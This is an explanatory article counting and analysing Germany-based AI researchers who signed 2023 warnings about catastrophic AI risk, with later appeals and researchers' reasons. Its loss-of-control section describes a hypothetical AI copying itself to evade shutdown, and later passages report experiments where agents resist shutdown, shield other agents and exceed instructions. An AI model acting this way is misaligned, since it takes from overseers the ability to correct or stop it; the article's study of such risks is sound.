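# German and Germany-based AI researchers who endorsed warnings of catastrophic AI risk

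## The two warnings of 2023 and AI research in Germany

In the spring of 2023 two non-profit organisations published short warnings about advanced artificial intelligence and invited people to sign them. In March the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months (the pause letter). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement). Prominent scientists signed both, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

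Germany has one of the larger AI research communities in the world, but only a few of its members signed the warnings. The lists of signatories don't explain why so few did, and they show only that those who signed agreed with the text, not why.

### The two texts

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, calls on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that month. A week later, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter opens by describing a race between laboratories to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. It then uses rhetorical questions to raise the dangers of machine-made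 propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, explains what the institute wanted. The pause would apply only to training runs beyond GPT-4, which very few companies could carry out. All other research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. Nobody can measure "more powerful" directly, so the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. It did not expect six months to be enough, but hoped that competing companies would use the time to agree on safer ways of working. The letter also lists six further responses, among them public oversight of very capable systems and of large stocks of computing power. Institute staff wrote the letter after consulting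 Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

The early list of signatories was unreliable. Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and false names appeared among the signatures, some of them added maliciously. The institute tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top. It also conceded that some genuine signatories disagreed with parts of the letter, and interviews suggest that this was common. Few of the signatories whose views appear in *Why They're Worried* (2023) had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the text, and very few because they thought it might bring about a pause. One doubted that any signatory had expected a pause. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of a person's views than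 it looks, even about the letter's central demand, a pause.

The *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco is so short that it leaves little room for partial disagreement. It declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, and has no deadline, addressee or proposed measure. According to its introduction, experts were discussing many AI risks but found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones, and a public list would let those who took them seriously see how many others did. Signing also worked differently, as the organisers verified each person by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They sorted the names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", a rough division that puts Dario Amodei, the head of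 the AI company Anthropic, in the first group and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the second.

The extinction statement proposes no measures, so a person who rejected a pause could sign it without contradiction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, although their companies were among the few that a pause would have affected. Someone who worried mainly about propaganda or jobs could sign the pause letter and still think extinction far-fetched. The extinction statement also doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. One signatory may have had in mind a machine that nobody can switch off, and another a group that uses AI to help design a virus.

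Both organisers acknowledged the harm that AI already does. The Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, spoke of confronting immediate and future risks together. Critics nonetheless raised the distraction objection, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

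### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its computer network and tells it to keep the network running. The staff notice that the system is making damaging changes and try to shut it down. But the system cannot keep the network running once it is off, so it has already copied itself to computers elsewhere, and the staff cannot stop it because they cannot find all the copies.

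If a criminal orders the same system to break into a hospital's network, that is misuse, because the system does what its user wants and the problem is the user. Bank software that turns down reliable borrowers because of where they live is an example of present harm. People already suffer from it, but the bank can withdraw it. Misuse and present harm overlap, since criminals already commit fraud with AI-generated voices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Germany, sorts risks by their source instead. It distinguishes malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market, and it lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

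Definitions of loss of control differ most on whether people could ever regain it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The international report of 2026 uses a stricter definition, which, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Even if regaining control were impossible, humanity could survive in a permanently marginal position.

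Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, rated twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature by how many people they harm and how badly, and by how hard they are to stop. They distinguished three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction. Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries are inexact, but the distinction helps in interpreting researchers' statements, because two people can both fear "loss of control" and mean events that differ by billions of lives.

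Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that recurs in these arguments, is AI that matches or exceeds people across the full range of intellectual tasks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute assumed that AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected, but admitted that it might be wrong. The fear of losing control of AI does not strictly depend on that assumption. Russell's argument requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", although some writers whom Stix and colleagues review tie the danger to machines more intelligent than humans.

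Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives two conditions for a loss of human control. Some systems would need abilities that let them undermine that control, and some would have to use those abilities, either because someone designed them to or because of a technical fault. Alignment research addresses the second condition. Stix and colleagues think success there might not be enough, because they expect that a well-aligned system could still break down in dangerous ways.

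Experts still disagree about how likely any of this is. The 2025 report found that some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity warranted attention. Two assessments published since the 2023 warnings have not resolved the disagreement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to existing systems that have used limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. It also widens the concept to include cases in which people passively hand over control without any machine resisting them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the plausibility of loss-of-control scenarios as weak but recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that could lead to them. These assessments can be reconciled,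 since a system can resist shutdown in a test without being able to escape control permanently.

### AI research in Germany

Two months before the pause letter, Plattform Lernende Systeme, an expert network that the federal research ministry founded in 2017, published *AI in Germany* (2023). The report ranks Germany sixth in the world by number of scientific AI publications but describes the country's figures for AI patents and start-ups as rather low or falling. Some companies did build large models, including Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which trained its own language models. But the pause was aimed at the few developers who could go beyond GPT-4, so hardly anyone in Germany would have had to interrupt their work.

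Most of the research happens in public institutions. The federal government and the states jointly fund six AI centres. Five are at universities, and the sixth is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), which works closely with industry. Tübingen, a university town south of Stuttgart, has an unusual concentration of machine learning research. The Max Planck Society, which runs institutes for basic research, has its Institute for Intelligent Systems there and in Stuttgart. The federal government's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Hochschulbildung* (2024), a written answer to parliament, lists the society's partnerships in the region: a joint centre with ETH Zurich since 2015, a research hub with Amazon, and Cyber Valley, an alliance of universities, institutes and companies.

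The society also started ELLIS, a European network for machine learning, in 2018. By August 2024, ELLIS had 41 units in 16 countries, including nine units in Germany. It also has its own research institute, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. DFKI helped found a second European network with similar aims, CLAIRE, which had 445 member groups and institutions, 62 of them German.

Many researchers at these places came from abroad. The Alexander von Humboldt Professorship aims to attract leading scientists who work in other countries, including Germans who left. Its holders are known as Humboldt Professors. According to the Bundesregierung (2025), universities filled 20 of these professorships in AI between 2020 and 2024, and the programme cost about 45 million euros up to 2025. "Germany-based" therefore describes where a researcher works, regardless of nationality.

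Huber, Huth and Alsabah (2020), in *KI-Forschung in Deutschland*, a paper for the digital industry association Bitkom, found at least 200 AI professors at German universities in July 2020. The number depends heavily on the definition, and they used a narrow one that excluded universities of applied sciences and every chair for which AI is a secondary interest. The professors they included worked in areas ranging from logic-based systems in Dresden to robotics in Bremen and machine learning in Freiburg, so many of them did not work on the kind of system that the warnings were about.

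A year earlier, Mah and Büching had searched the website of every German higher education institution on behalf of the research ministry and counted 192 professorships with an AI focus (*Künstliche Intelligenz in Studium und Lehre*, 2019). They stressed that the true number was unknown because there was no agreed definition. They found 32 in Berlin, where the city's own government put the number at more than 100. They found 24 in Baden-Württemberg, but two years later the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg claimed more than 180 in that state alone, including robotics (*Bundesweit die meisten KI-Professuren in Baden-Württemberg*, 2021).

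The federal government had promised 100 additional AI professorships and reached that number by January 2023. The OECD gives 150 for 2018 to 2023. A breakdown from Plattform Lernende Systeme for July 2024 also lists 150, of which 85 came from a programme for younger academics and 54 went to people appointed from abroad.

These posts cannot all be added to Bitkom's 200, because some were already in that count and others were only labelled as new. Huber and colleagues describe a Humboldt Professorship in Tübingen that the authorities had settled before the AI strategy appeared and then relabelled as part of it. When the government reported its first 28 new posts in 2020, 15 came from a general programme that dated from 2016. Opposition members of parliament objected to the count, and the government replied in its *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren* that leaving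 out established programmes would distort the picture more than counting them.

German universities had an estimated 300 or so AI professors in the spring of 2023, with 200 as a cautious minimum. Professors were a minority of those who could have signed. The chairs in Bitkom's survey employed about 1,700 other staff, and the survey did not include the Max Planck institutes or DFKI.

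## Signature lists: who in Germany signed

An October 2024 copy of the extinction statement lists eight academics at German universities among its AI scientists. That is just under 3% of the roughly 300 AI professors Germany had when the statement came out. The true number may be higher, because the page displayed only part of the list. Britain has 23 academics in the same group and France has three. No country in continental Europe has more than Germany.

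### The extinction statement

Nine of the signatories whom the organisers classed as AI scientists have a German employer. The Center for AI Safety published each signatory's post and employer but not their nationality, so the list doesn't show how many signatories are German. Some Germans may have signed from universities or companies abroad.

| Signatory | Post on the list | On the copy of 31 May 2023 |
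|---|---|---|
| Frank Hutter | Professor of machine learning and head of the ELLIS unit, University of Freiburg | yes |
| Abhinav Valada | Professor, University of Freiburg | no |
| Holger Hoos | Humboldt Professor of AI, RWTH Aachen University, and University of Leiden | yes |
| Hector Geffner | Humboldt Professor, RWTH Aachen University | no |
| Ansgar Steland | Professor of stochastics, RWTH Aachen University | yes |
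| Sven Behnke | Professor for autonomous intelligent systems, University of Bonn | no |
| Joachim Weickert | Professor of mathematics and computer science, Saarland University | yes |
| André Platzer | Humboldt Professor for AI, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology | no |
| Gregor Joeris | Chief technology officer, SERgroup | no |

Joeris is the only one of the nine from industry. His entry lists SERgroup, a German software company, but no location. Most company entries also omit the location, so any count by country is incomplete. Dozens of signatories work for Google or Google DeepMind, for example, and the list doesn't show whether an employee is in Munich or London. The count of eight academics is therefore more reliable than the count of nine, and the proportions below use it.

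All eight are professors, but their fields differ. Behnke holds a chair in autonomous systems, and Steland works on stochastics, the mathematics of random processes. Five of the eight work in Aachen or Freiburg.

Another nine Germany-based people appear among the "Other Notable Figures". Two of them could as easily have been in the first group. Stefan Tai is a professor of computer science at TU Berlin. Martin Lercher of Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf has no subject beside his name here, but he appears as a professor of computer science on a list from 2025. The other seven come from further afield:

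- Paul Rainey, a professor at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology
- Götz Neuneck, co-chair of the Federation of German Scientists
- Torsten Reil, co-head of the defence company Helsing
- Huw Price, a philosopher and professor emeritus at Bonn
- Stefan Heinemann, who teaches ethics at the FOM University of Applied Sciences
- Ronald Freytag, a professor of psychology in Berlin
- Brent Goff, chief news anchor at the broadcaster DW

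Signatories may have influenced which group they were listed in. A printout of the Center for AI Safety's page from 2024 includes the form for new signatures, with fields for a work email address, title and affiliation, and the category "I am an AI scientist". A computer scientist who did not choose that category could have been listed among the notable figures. With Tai and Lercher, the number of academics in AI or computer science rises from eight to ten.

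The number of German entries a reader finds also depends on which copy of the list they check. The Center for AI Safety's page of January 2026 displays 50 names, none with a German employer. The printout from 2024 shows more of the list and includes one Germany-based signatory, Hutter. The copy from October 2024 is longer still, with several hundred names, but it also ends with a "Show More" button, so any count taken from it is a minimum.

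### Who signed at once and who later

The statement came out on Tuesday 30 May 2023, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported it the same day. The Internet Archive captured the Center for AI Safety's list the following afternoon. A mirror of that capture on an unrelated site already includes Hutter, Hoos, Steland and Weickert, as well as Price and Freytag. The mirror is weaker evidence than the archive's own page, because whoever runs the site could have altered the text, but the names and their order agree closely with the copy of October 2024.

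Behnke, Geffner, Platzer, Valada and Joeris were probably added to the list after the earlier copy was made. They do not appear in that copy, but it breaks off at a "Show More" button, so their names could have been in the hidden part. Their later position on the list is better evidence. The organisers kept the order of the names nearly unchanged and inserted new ones in between, and in October 2024 each of the five stands between two people who were adjacent in May 2023. Behnke, for example, stands between Price and the philosopher William MacAskill, who came immediately after Price in May. If Behnke had already been in the hidden part, someone would have had to move him up.

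Four of the eight academics had signed by the day after publication, and the other four probably signed over the following sixteen months, roughly. The early four may not have been invited before publication, because the page already had a sign-up form on 31 May, and someone who read about the statement on Tuesday could have been on the list by Wednesday.

### How large a share signed

Eight signatories among 300 professors is 2.7 per cent, or 4 per cent using the cautious minimum of 200 professors. Both figures are approximate because the signatories and the professors come from different counts. The narrow definition behind the minimum of 200 may exclude Steland, who works in stochastics, and Weickert, who works in mathematics. Without them, the share is 2 to 3 per cent. Adding Tai and Lercher to the original eight makes it 3 to 5 per cent.

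The hidden part of the list could raise the share further. If it doubled the number of Germany-based AI scientists to sixteen, all of them academics, the share would be between 5 and 8 per cent, still a small minority.

These proportions apply only to professors. No doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher from Germany is listed among the AI scientists, but the list includes few junior academics from any country, so their absence is not evidence of what younger researchers in Germany think.

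The share is much higher among the Humboldt Professors. A group of them met in Aachen on 27 and 28 September 2023 and unanimously adopted proposals to the federal government, mainly about research funding and computing power. The Humboldt Foundation's *Sieben Empfehlungen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI) an die Deutsche Bundesregierung* (2023) sets out the proposals, and the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg's *AI recommendations for the German government* lists the 19 professors who signed them. Three of the 19, Hoos, Geffner and Platzer, also signed the extinction statement. That is 16 per cent, or four to six times the share among AI professors as a whole.

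Chance is an unlikely explanation for the three signatures among these 19 professors, although the numbers are small. If eight signatures fell at random among 300 professors, a given group of 19 would include three or more signatories about 1% of the time, or about 3% with 200 professors. But this calculation assumes that each person decided independently. Hoos and Geffner both work at Aachen, and one may have told the other about the statement. Two of the four Aachen professors in the group signed, but only one of the 15 who worked elsewhere, Platzer, did.

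The other 16 didn't necessarily oppose the extinction statement. All 19 signed the recommendations to the government because they had drafted them together at a meeting. The extinction statement reached researchers one at a time, if at all, and the list doesn't record who received a request and declined, who never heard of it, and who meant to sign but forgot.

The most conspicuous gap in the list also calls for caution. Nobody on it gives an employer in Tübingen, despite the machine learning research done there. The only signatory from the Max Planck Society is Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, and there are none from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. None of the AI scientists on the list is from a university in Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt or Dresden.

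The lack of signatories from Tübingen is less surprising given how few people signed anywhere. Mah and Büching counted only 24 AI professorships in all of Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Tübingen. If each professor signs with a probability of 8 in 300, a group of 24 will produce no signatures about half the time. Two other universities in the state, Freiburg and Karlsruhe, supplied three of the eight signatories. The missing names are therefore weak evidence of what Tübingen researchers thought, which has to be judged from what they said and wrote.

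### Germany beside Toronto, Britain and France

The table uses the same copy of the list to compare Germany with other places. It counts academics whom the organisers classed as AI scientists and shows how many were already in the copy of 31 May 2023.

| Place | October 2024 | Of these, on 31 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23 | 13 |
| University of Toronto | 10 | 7 |
| Germany | 8 | 4 |
| France | 3 | 2 |

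The University of Toronto has more signatories in this group than all of Germany. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and the first name on the list, and five others from computer science. Another five people from the university are among the notable figures.

Britain's 23 signatories include three people with a second post, such as David Silver, whose entry lists both Google DeepMind and University College London. Without them the total is 20. Seven of the 23 are at Oxford, nearly as many as in all of Germany. Britain has a smaller population than Germany and about three and a half times as many signatories per head.

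France has three signatories, about half the German figure per head. Spain, Sweden and Portugal also have three each, and none of the AI scientists lists a Swiss university as an employer. Austria has two signatories but only about a ninth of Germany's population, so its per-head figure is twice Germany's. One or two signatures more or less would change most of these rankings.

A fairer comparison would divide each country's signatories by its number of AI professors. But estimates of that number vary widely with the definition even within Germany, and German rules for counting them would not carry over to France or Britain. The raw numbers support only the conclusion that few AI professors signed in Germany and in most neighbouring countries. Britain and Toronto are the exceptions. An explanation specific to Germany would not explain why few signed in France.

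Signatures cluster at Toronto and Oxford, and on a smaller scale at Aachen and Freiburg, perhaps partly because colleagues passed the statement on to each other. The clusters could also arise because people who worry about AI tend to work in the same departments, or because these universities employ many AI researchers. The list alone is not enough to determine which of these explanations apply.

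A signature also does not show how strongly the signer believed in the danger. A professor who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in three can both call reducing that risk a global priority.

### The pause letter

The pause letter's signatories in Germany are much harder to count. The letter had 30,000 signatures by 5 May, according to Science Surf's blog post *Call for an AI moratorium* (2023), and the Future of Life Institute had vouched only for the names at the top. Searching the list for German universities would turn up professors, students and possibly impostors, and the result could not be compared with the number of AI professors the way the extinction statement's list can.

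A researcher's own public statement that he or she signed is better evidence than an entry on the early list. The Science Surf blogger, for instance, reports having signed and adds that others may have done so for other reasons. Such statements are more likely to come from people who talk to journalists or write blogs, so they can confirm individual signatures but cannot give a total.

The two 2023 lists should not be added together either, because they overlap to an unknown extent and the signatories called for different things in each.

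### The lists of 2025 and 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in 2025, asks governments to agree on international limits that AI must not cross. None of the nine Germany-based AI scientists who signed in 2023 appears among its *Individual Signatories* in a copy from May 2026. Of the nine notable figures, Lercher and Price appear, but Price is listed with his Cambridge title instead of his Bonn one. Under the rule used here, he counts as based in Germany in 2023 and in Britain in 2025, although the list doesn't indicate that he moved.

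None of the eight German academics signed the red lines list, but most signatories elsewhere did not sign again either, so the Germans' absence does not show that they changed their minds. Of the 36 academics from Britain, France and Toronto in the table above, nine (one in four) also signed the red lines list, including Philip Torr of Oxford and Sheila McIlraith of Toronto. If each of the eight Germans had the same chance of signing again, the probability that none would is about one in ten. The list also does not show whether anyone asked them to sign.

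The call did attract other people from German computer science. The initial signatories included Lercher and Martin Mauve, who works at the same university and directs the Heine Center for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science in Düsseldorf. Katharina Morik, who co-founded the Lamarr Institute, a centre for machine learning, and formerly held the chair for artificial intelligence at TU Dortmund, signed later. H. Siegfried Stiehl, a retired professor of informatics in Hamburg, also signed, as did Gerard de Melo of Potsdam and Marco Caccamo of TU Munich, both listed only as professors. Including Lercher, six of these signatories are current or former professors. Deborah Kanubala, a doctoral student in machine learning at Saarland University, signed too. No one from Tübingen appears on this list either.

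The number of German names stayed about as low as in 2023, though all but one of the people were different. Support for such warnings among Germany-based computer scientists is therefore somewhat wider than either list alone suggests. Together, the lists contain fifteen different current or former professors, if Tai and Lercher are included: the ten from 2023, and Mauve, Morik, Stiehl, de Melo and Caccamo. But the two texts differ, and a person can want firm limits on AI because of surveillance or autonomous weapons and still doubt that it threatens human survival.

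Near the end of the red lines list, seven of eight consecutive entries belong to people at German institutions. Caccamo is the first, followed by a professor of law and philosophy in Berlin, a scholar of Slavic studies and two other professors in Heidelberg, a doctoral student at a Max Planck school, a researcher from a French institution, and a professor at Humboldt University in Berlin. If the names are roughly in the order in which people signed, an email or a news report most likely reached several German universities at about the same time, since seven scholars from such different fields are unlikely to have arrived at the same view of AI in the same few days.

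In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that such AI can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The blogger thezvi reported 32,214 signatories in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The institute's page later listed 71,390, of whom 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, from the campaign site PauseAI, gives a figure of more than 130,000.

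These totals do not measure opinion among AI researchers in Germany, because they include the general public and do not separate signatories by country or profession. The names at the top of the list include Bengio, Hinton and Russell, but also Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. It is unclear whether any of the nine signed this statement.

Two German appeals from 2026 come from campaigners. PauseAI's site promotes a "KI-Gipfel-Appell" (AI summit appeal) but does not name its signatories on the same page. In January 2026 the group's German branch entered a demand in the Bundestag's lobby register, where organisations declare what they want from lawmakers. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026) calls for a ban on superintelligence under international law and an agency modelled on the International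 Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. It states the organisation's position and has no researchers' signatures. German researchers may have issued a separate appeal that year.

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies warned of a loss of control and appealed to Washington for the means to slow AI progress, as News.at's *Mehr als 1.000 Experten fordern KI-Bremsmechanismus* (2026) reported. Their letter, the largest from inside the industry that year, was not German either.

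In September 2026, after the head of Anthropic had called for slower development of powerful models, the Science Media Center, which collects expert statements for journalists, published the views of nine researchers in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). Hoos, who spoke up again here, is the only Germany-based signatory of 2023 among them. Two others, Philipp Hennig and Jonas Geiping, work in Tübingen. According to the center's summary, the researchers favour regulation and evaluation and regard the risks as real but hard to measure. Each researcher answered separately and was not asked to endorse a shared text.

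## Interviews and essays: the reasons they gave

In a 2023 interview with the Humboldt Foundation, Hoos, who also signed the extinction statement, explained why he had signed the pause letter. He wanted better rules and a publicly funded European research centre, and he barely touched on catastrophe. Fred Hamprecht, a professor in Heidelberg, published an essay in February 2024 on how AI could wipe out humanity, and concluded that its development should continue. He does not appear among the Germany-based signatories of the extinction statement.

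### Hoos: rules and public money

In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, Hoos said that researchers could use a six-month pause to find the weaknesses of current systems, and governments could use it to work out which regulations would reduce the risks. He did not name the risks. The interviewer doubted that six months would be enough, since the EU had already spent two years on its AI Act. Hoos agreed that more time would be better but thought a longer pause unrealistic. He valued the letter for starting a public debate about whether people want to let such technology "run wild".

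The closest Hoos came to describing loss of control was the phrase "run wild". He used it straight after talking about regulation, so he may have meant badly regulated products that people could still switch off.

Only the first two of his seven answers to the Humboldt Foundation concern the pause. The rest are about what he wanted Europe to do. He said Microsoft and Google led the field almost alone, and he thought it bad for a few profit-driven American corporations to control a key technology that smaller companies had to buy from them. He hoped that governments would invest in AI as they had in sequencing the human genome. He wanted the EU to set up a large AI centre for about 10 billion euros, more than 200 times what the German programme for Humboldt Professors in AI had cost up to 2025. By his account, fairly advanced plans for the centre already existed, so at least that part of his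 programme predated the letter.

Hoos called the proposed research centre a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would be open to researchers from any country and would help European AI companies grow up around it. Asked whether Europe could still catch up, he pointed to Airbus, which most experts had given no chance against Boeing.

Hoos's hope that Europe would soon have public language models that could compete with GPT-4 fits awkwardly with the pause letter's call to slow down. The letter allowed this, because it applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Europe could have used the six months to close the gap. After that, the centre would have been one more competitor in the race that the letter was meant to interrupt. His position makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who builds the systems and how carefully, since a public laboratory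 has less reason to rush a product to market. But if very capable systems are dangerous whoever builds them, another developer that shares its work openly increases the danger.

When Hoos discussed safety, he meant product safety. More and more software contains AI-written code, and errors in that code cause security holes, economic losses and untrustworthy computer systems. He wanted public authorities to take charge of this problem, and he mentioned climate protection as another task for the centre. He did not mention extinction.

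The interview is an incomplete record of Hoos's views. The interviewer asked mostly about Europe's prospects and never asked whether AI could kill everyone. The extinction statement, which Hoos had signed by 31 May, may not yet have existed when they spoke. By December he was calling for a ban on research aimed at AGI, which goes much further than anything he said in the interview. The Science Media Center Germany's *Transkript AGI und Alignment* (2023) documents the briefing where he called for the ban.

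His wish for public research does not explain why he signed the extinction statement when most of his colleagues didn't. All 19 Humboldt Professors behind the recommendations that the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg published also wanted the government to spend more effectively on AI, but only three of them signed it.

### Hutter and the other signatories

Frank Hutter's reasons are harder to establish. He contributed to "Risiken aktueller KI-Forschung" (risks of current AI research), a collection of expert statements listed under 3 April 2023 in the Science Media Center Germany's profile *Prof. Dr. Frank Hutter*. Universität Tübingen announced the next day that Jessica Heesen had also contributed. The center filed the collection under ethics, language models and general artificial intelligence, so Hutter was commenting on the pause letter's subject within a week of the first news reports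 about it.

The title and keywords do not show whether he thought AGI was near or dangerous, or whether he supported a pause. Even a strong warning in early April would have come eight weeks before the text he signed.

His later interviews were about other subjects, judging by their producers' descriptions. In December 2024 he was a guest on the Cyber Valley podcast, in an episode that the German science news service idw announced as *How AutoML Creates New Opportunities for Europe* (2024). Cyber Valley said the conversation was about AI's power to bring positive change, with sections on models for tabular data and on automated machine learning (AutoML), the field for which Hutter is best known. The summary does not mention catastrophic risk, but this is weak evidence that he changed his mind, since an organisation promoting its own podcast is unlikely to lead with human extinction.

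AutoML is relevant to the fear of losing control because it uses AI to do part of AI development. But neither description of the podcast supports the conclusion that Hutter signed because of his firsthand knowledge of this work.

Hutter's entry on the signature list gives only Freiburg, but according to the podcast announcement he had recently joined the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, so at least one signatory now works there.

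In an undated interview with uniCROSS, a media outlet at the University of Freiburg, Hutter discussed how AI could serve social purposes. In their introduction, the editors wrote about present harms, saying that large companies have been the main users of AI so far and that the technology can reproduce unjust structures. A research paper on extreme AI risks that Hutter co-authored is better evidence of his views on catastrophe.

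Geffner, Behnke, Weickert, Platzer, Valada, Steland and Tai signed without giving reasons, and their fields don't indicate what their reasons were. For example, nobody could have predicted from Hoos's chair in AI methodology that he would talk about Airbus.

### Hamprecht: extinction without a halt

Hamprecht develops machine learning methods for the natural sciences and is a director of Heidelberg University's centre for scientific computing. In *Im Gespräch mit ChatGPT*, Hamprecht (2024) asked whether developing AI further is right or wrong. The essay developed from a talk to the university's senate and council and appeared in its research magazine.

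ChatGPT is named as the second author. Hamprecht developed the argument in several conversations with it, turned the result into an outline, and had the model write most of the English text. Another AI system translated that into German, and light editing followed. The wording is therefore poor evidence of how worried he is. For example, alignment is described as a possible "existential necessity", but that phrase may well be the model's. The outline and the conclusions are better evidence, because he chose to publish them under his name after presenting the subject to his university's governing bodies.

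Hamprecht compares the language models of 2023 to a brain in a vat. They have absorbed enormous amounts of text but can hardly perceive the world or act on it. He then imagines giving such a system millions of cameras and microphones, a robot arm, or a small swarm of drones.

He concedes that nobody has shown AGI to be feasible, but he sees no compelling argument against it. Based on existing systems, he thinks AGI may require only a powerful enough computer and enough data. He writes that many researchers had drastically revised their expectations in the previous year, and that the idea that AGI could arrive within our children's lifetime had entered the scientific mainstream.

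Hamprecht argues that an AI that could do what people do would be dangerous enough if it also knew more, worked faster and could copy itself from one computer to another. He mentions that an AI might improve itself in an ever faster cycle, but his argument, unlike some versions, does not depend on this possibility.

Such a system could threaten people without any malice, because staying in operation and gaining power or resources help with almost any task. In Hamprecht's example, an AI has the task of maximising world food production or limiting climate change, and works out that the most direct way is to manipulate people, coerce them or kill large numbers of them. He thinks an unrestrained AI with high intelligence and endless patience could kill every human being. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons could destroy society, but he reports that people today tend to doubt that they could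 cause human extinction.

Hamprecht's argument is weakest where it moves from what would help an AI system to what the system would do. Power is useful to most human organisations too, and many stay within the law, partly because others watch them. Hamprecht offers no experiment to show that AI systems would behave differently, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is. But he limits the claim to systems whose makers have not carefully aligned them with human values, and he calls alignment an unsolved problem.

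Even so, Hamprecht rejects a halt because states and companies compete, and whoever stops gives the others a military, economic or technological advantage. He concludes that it is right to develop AI beyond its current level, because hostile states and criminal organisations exist. But he also wants international talks on "arms control" for AI, and tightly controlled global efforts to prevent or at least delay an "explosion" of AI. He thinks a university with as many disciplines as Heidelberg may have a duty to work on alignment, and should start now.

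His case against halting is strongest against a country or company that stops alone, whereas the pause letter asked all laboratories to stop together. He could answer that some would cheat, but cheating would undermine his arms control just as easily. Both proposals need rivals who can reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. They differ mainly in when restraint would begin. The Future of Life Institute would have started at GPT-4. Hamprecht would instead let development continue and try to stop short of the explosion, but he does not specify how anyone would recognise that it was about to happen.

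### Gradual loss of control

By September 2026, German researchers could cite incidents as well as thought experiments. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart, is also not among the Germany-based signatories of the extinction statement. In statements by him and his colleagues, he described loss of control as a gradual process that people don't notice. He said they hand decisions to systems whose individual outputs nobody checks any more, and eventually lack the time and the technical means to take those decisions back.

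Hagendorff pointed to experiments in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, get around shutdown commands, protect other agents from shutdown and pursue goals beyond their instructions. Such agents do little damage while their reach is limited, but the damage grows as they gain autonomy and access rights. That summer, autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Hagendorff regarded the attack as an example of this pattern.

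The AI agents Hagendorff describes already act on the world, which Hamprecht's brain in a vat could hardly do. They don't need superhuman intelligence to cause trouble, because people keep granting them access. Hagendorff considers a sudden, large-scale takeover unlikely. He expects a chain of small incidents in which people give up a little more control each time, while alignment remains unsolved. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the chain would begin with deviations, but Hagendorff doesn't predict whether it would stop there or end in permanent loss of control.

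Hagendorff also dismissed the estimate that AI has a ten per cent chance of wiping out humanity. He called such figures false precision because no method leads to that number. This view is compatible with endorsing the extinction statement, which contains no number, but he did not say he would endorse it.

Hagendorff agreed with the direction of the slowdown Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed, but doubted that it would work. Amodei's plan depended on the United States extending its lead over China, and Hagendorff thought a national arms race would be hard to combine with a coordinated slowdown. Hamprecht had cited the same rivalry as a reason not to stop.

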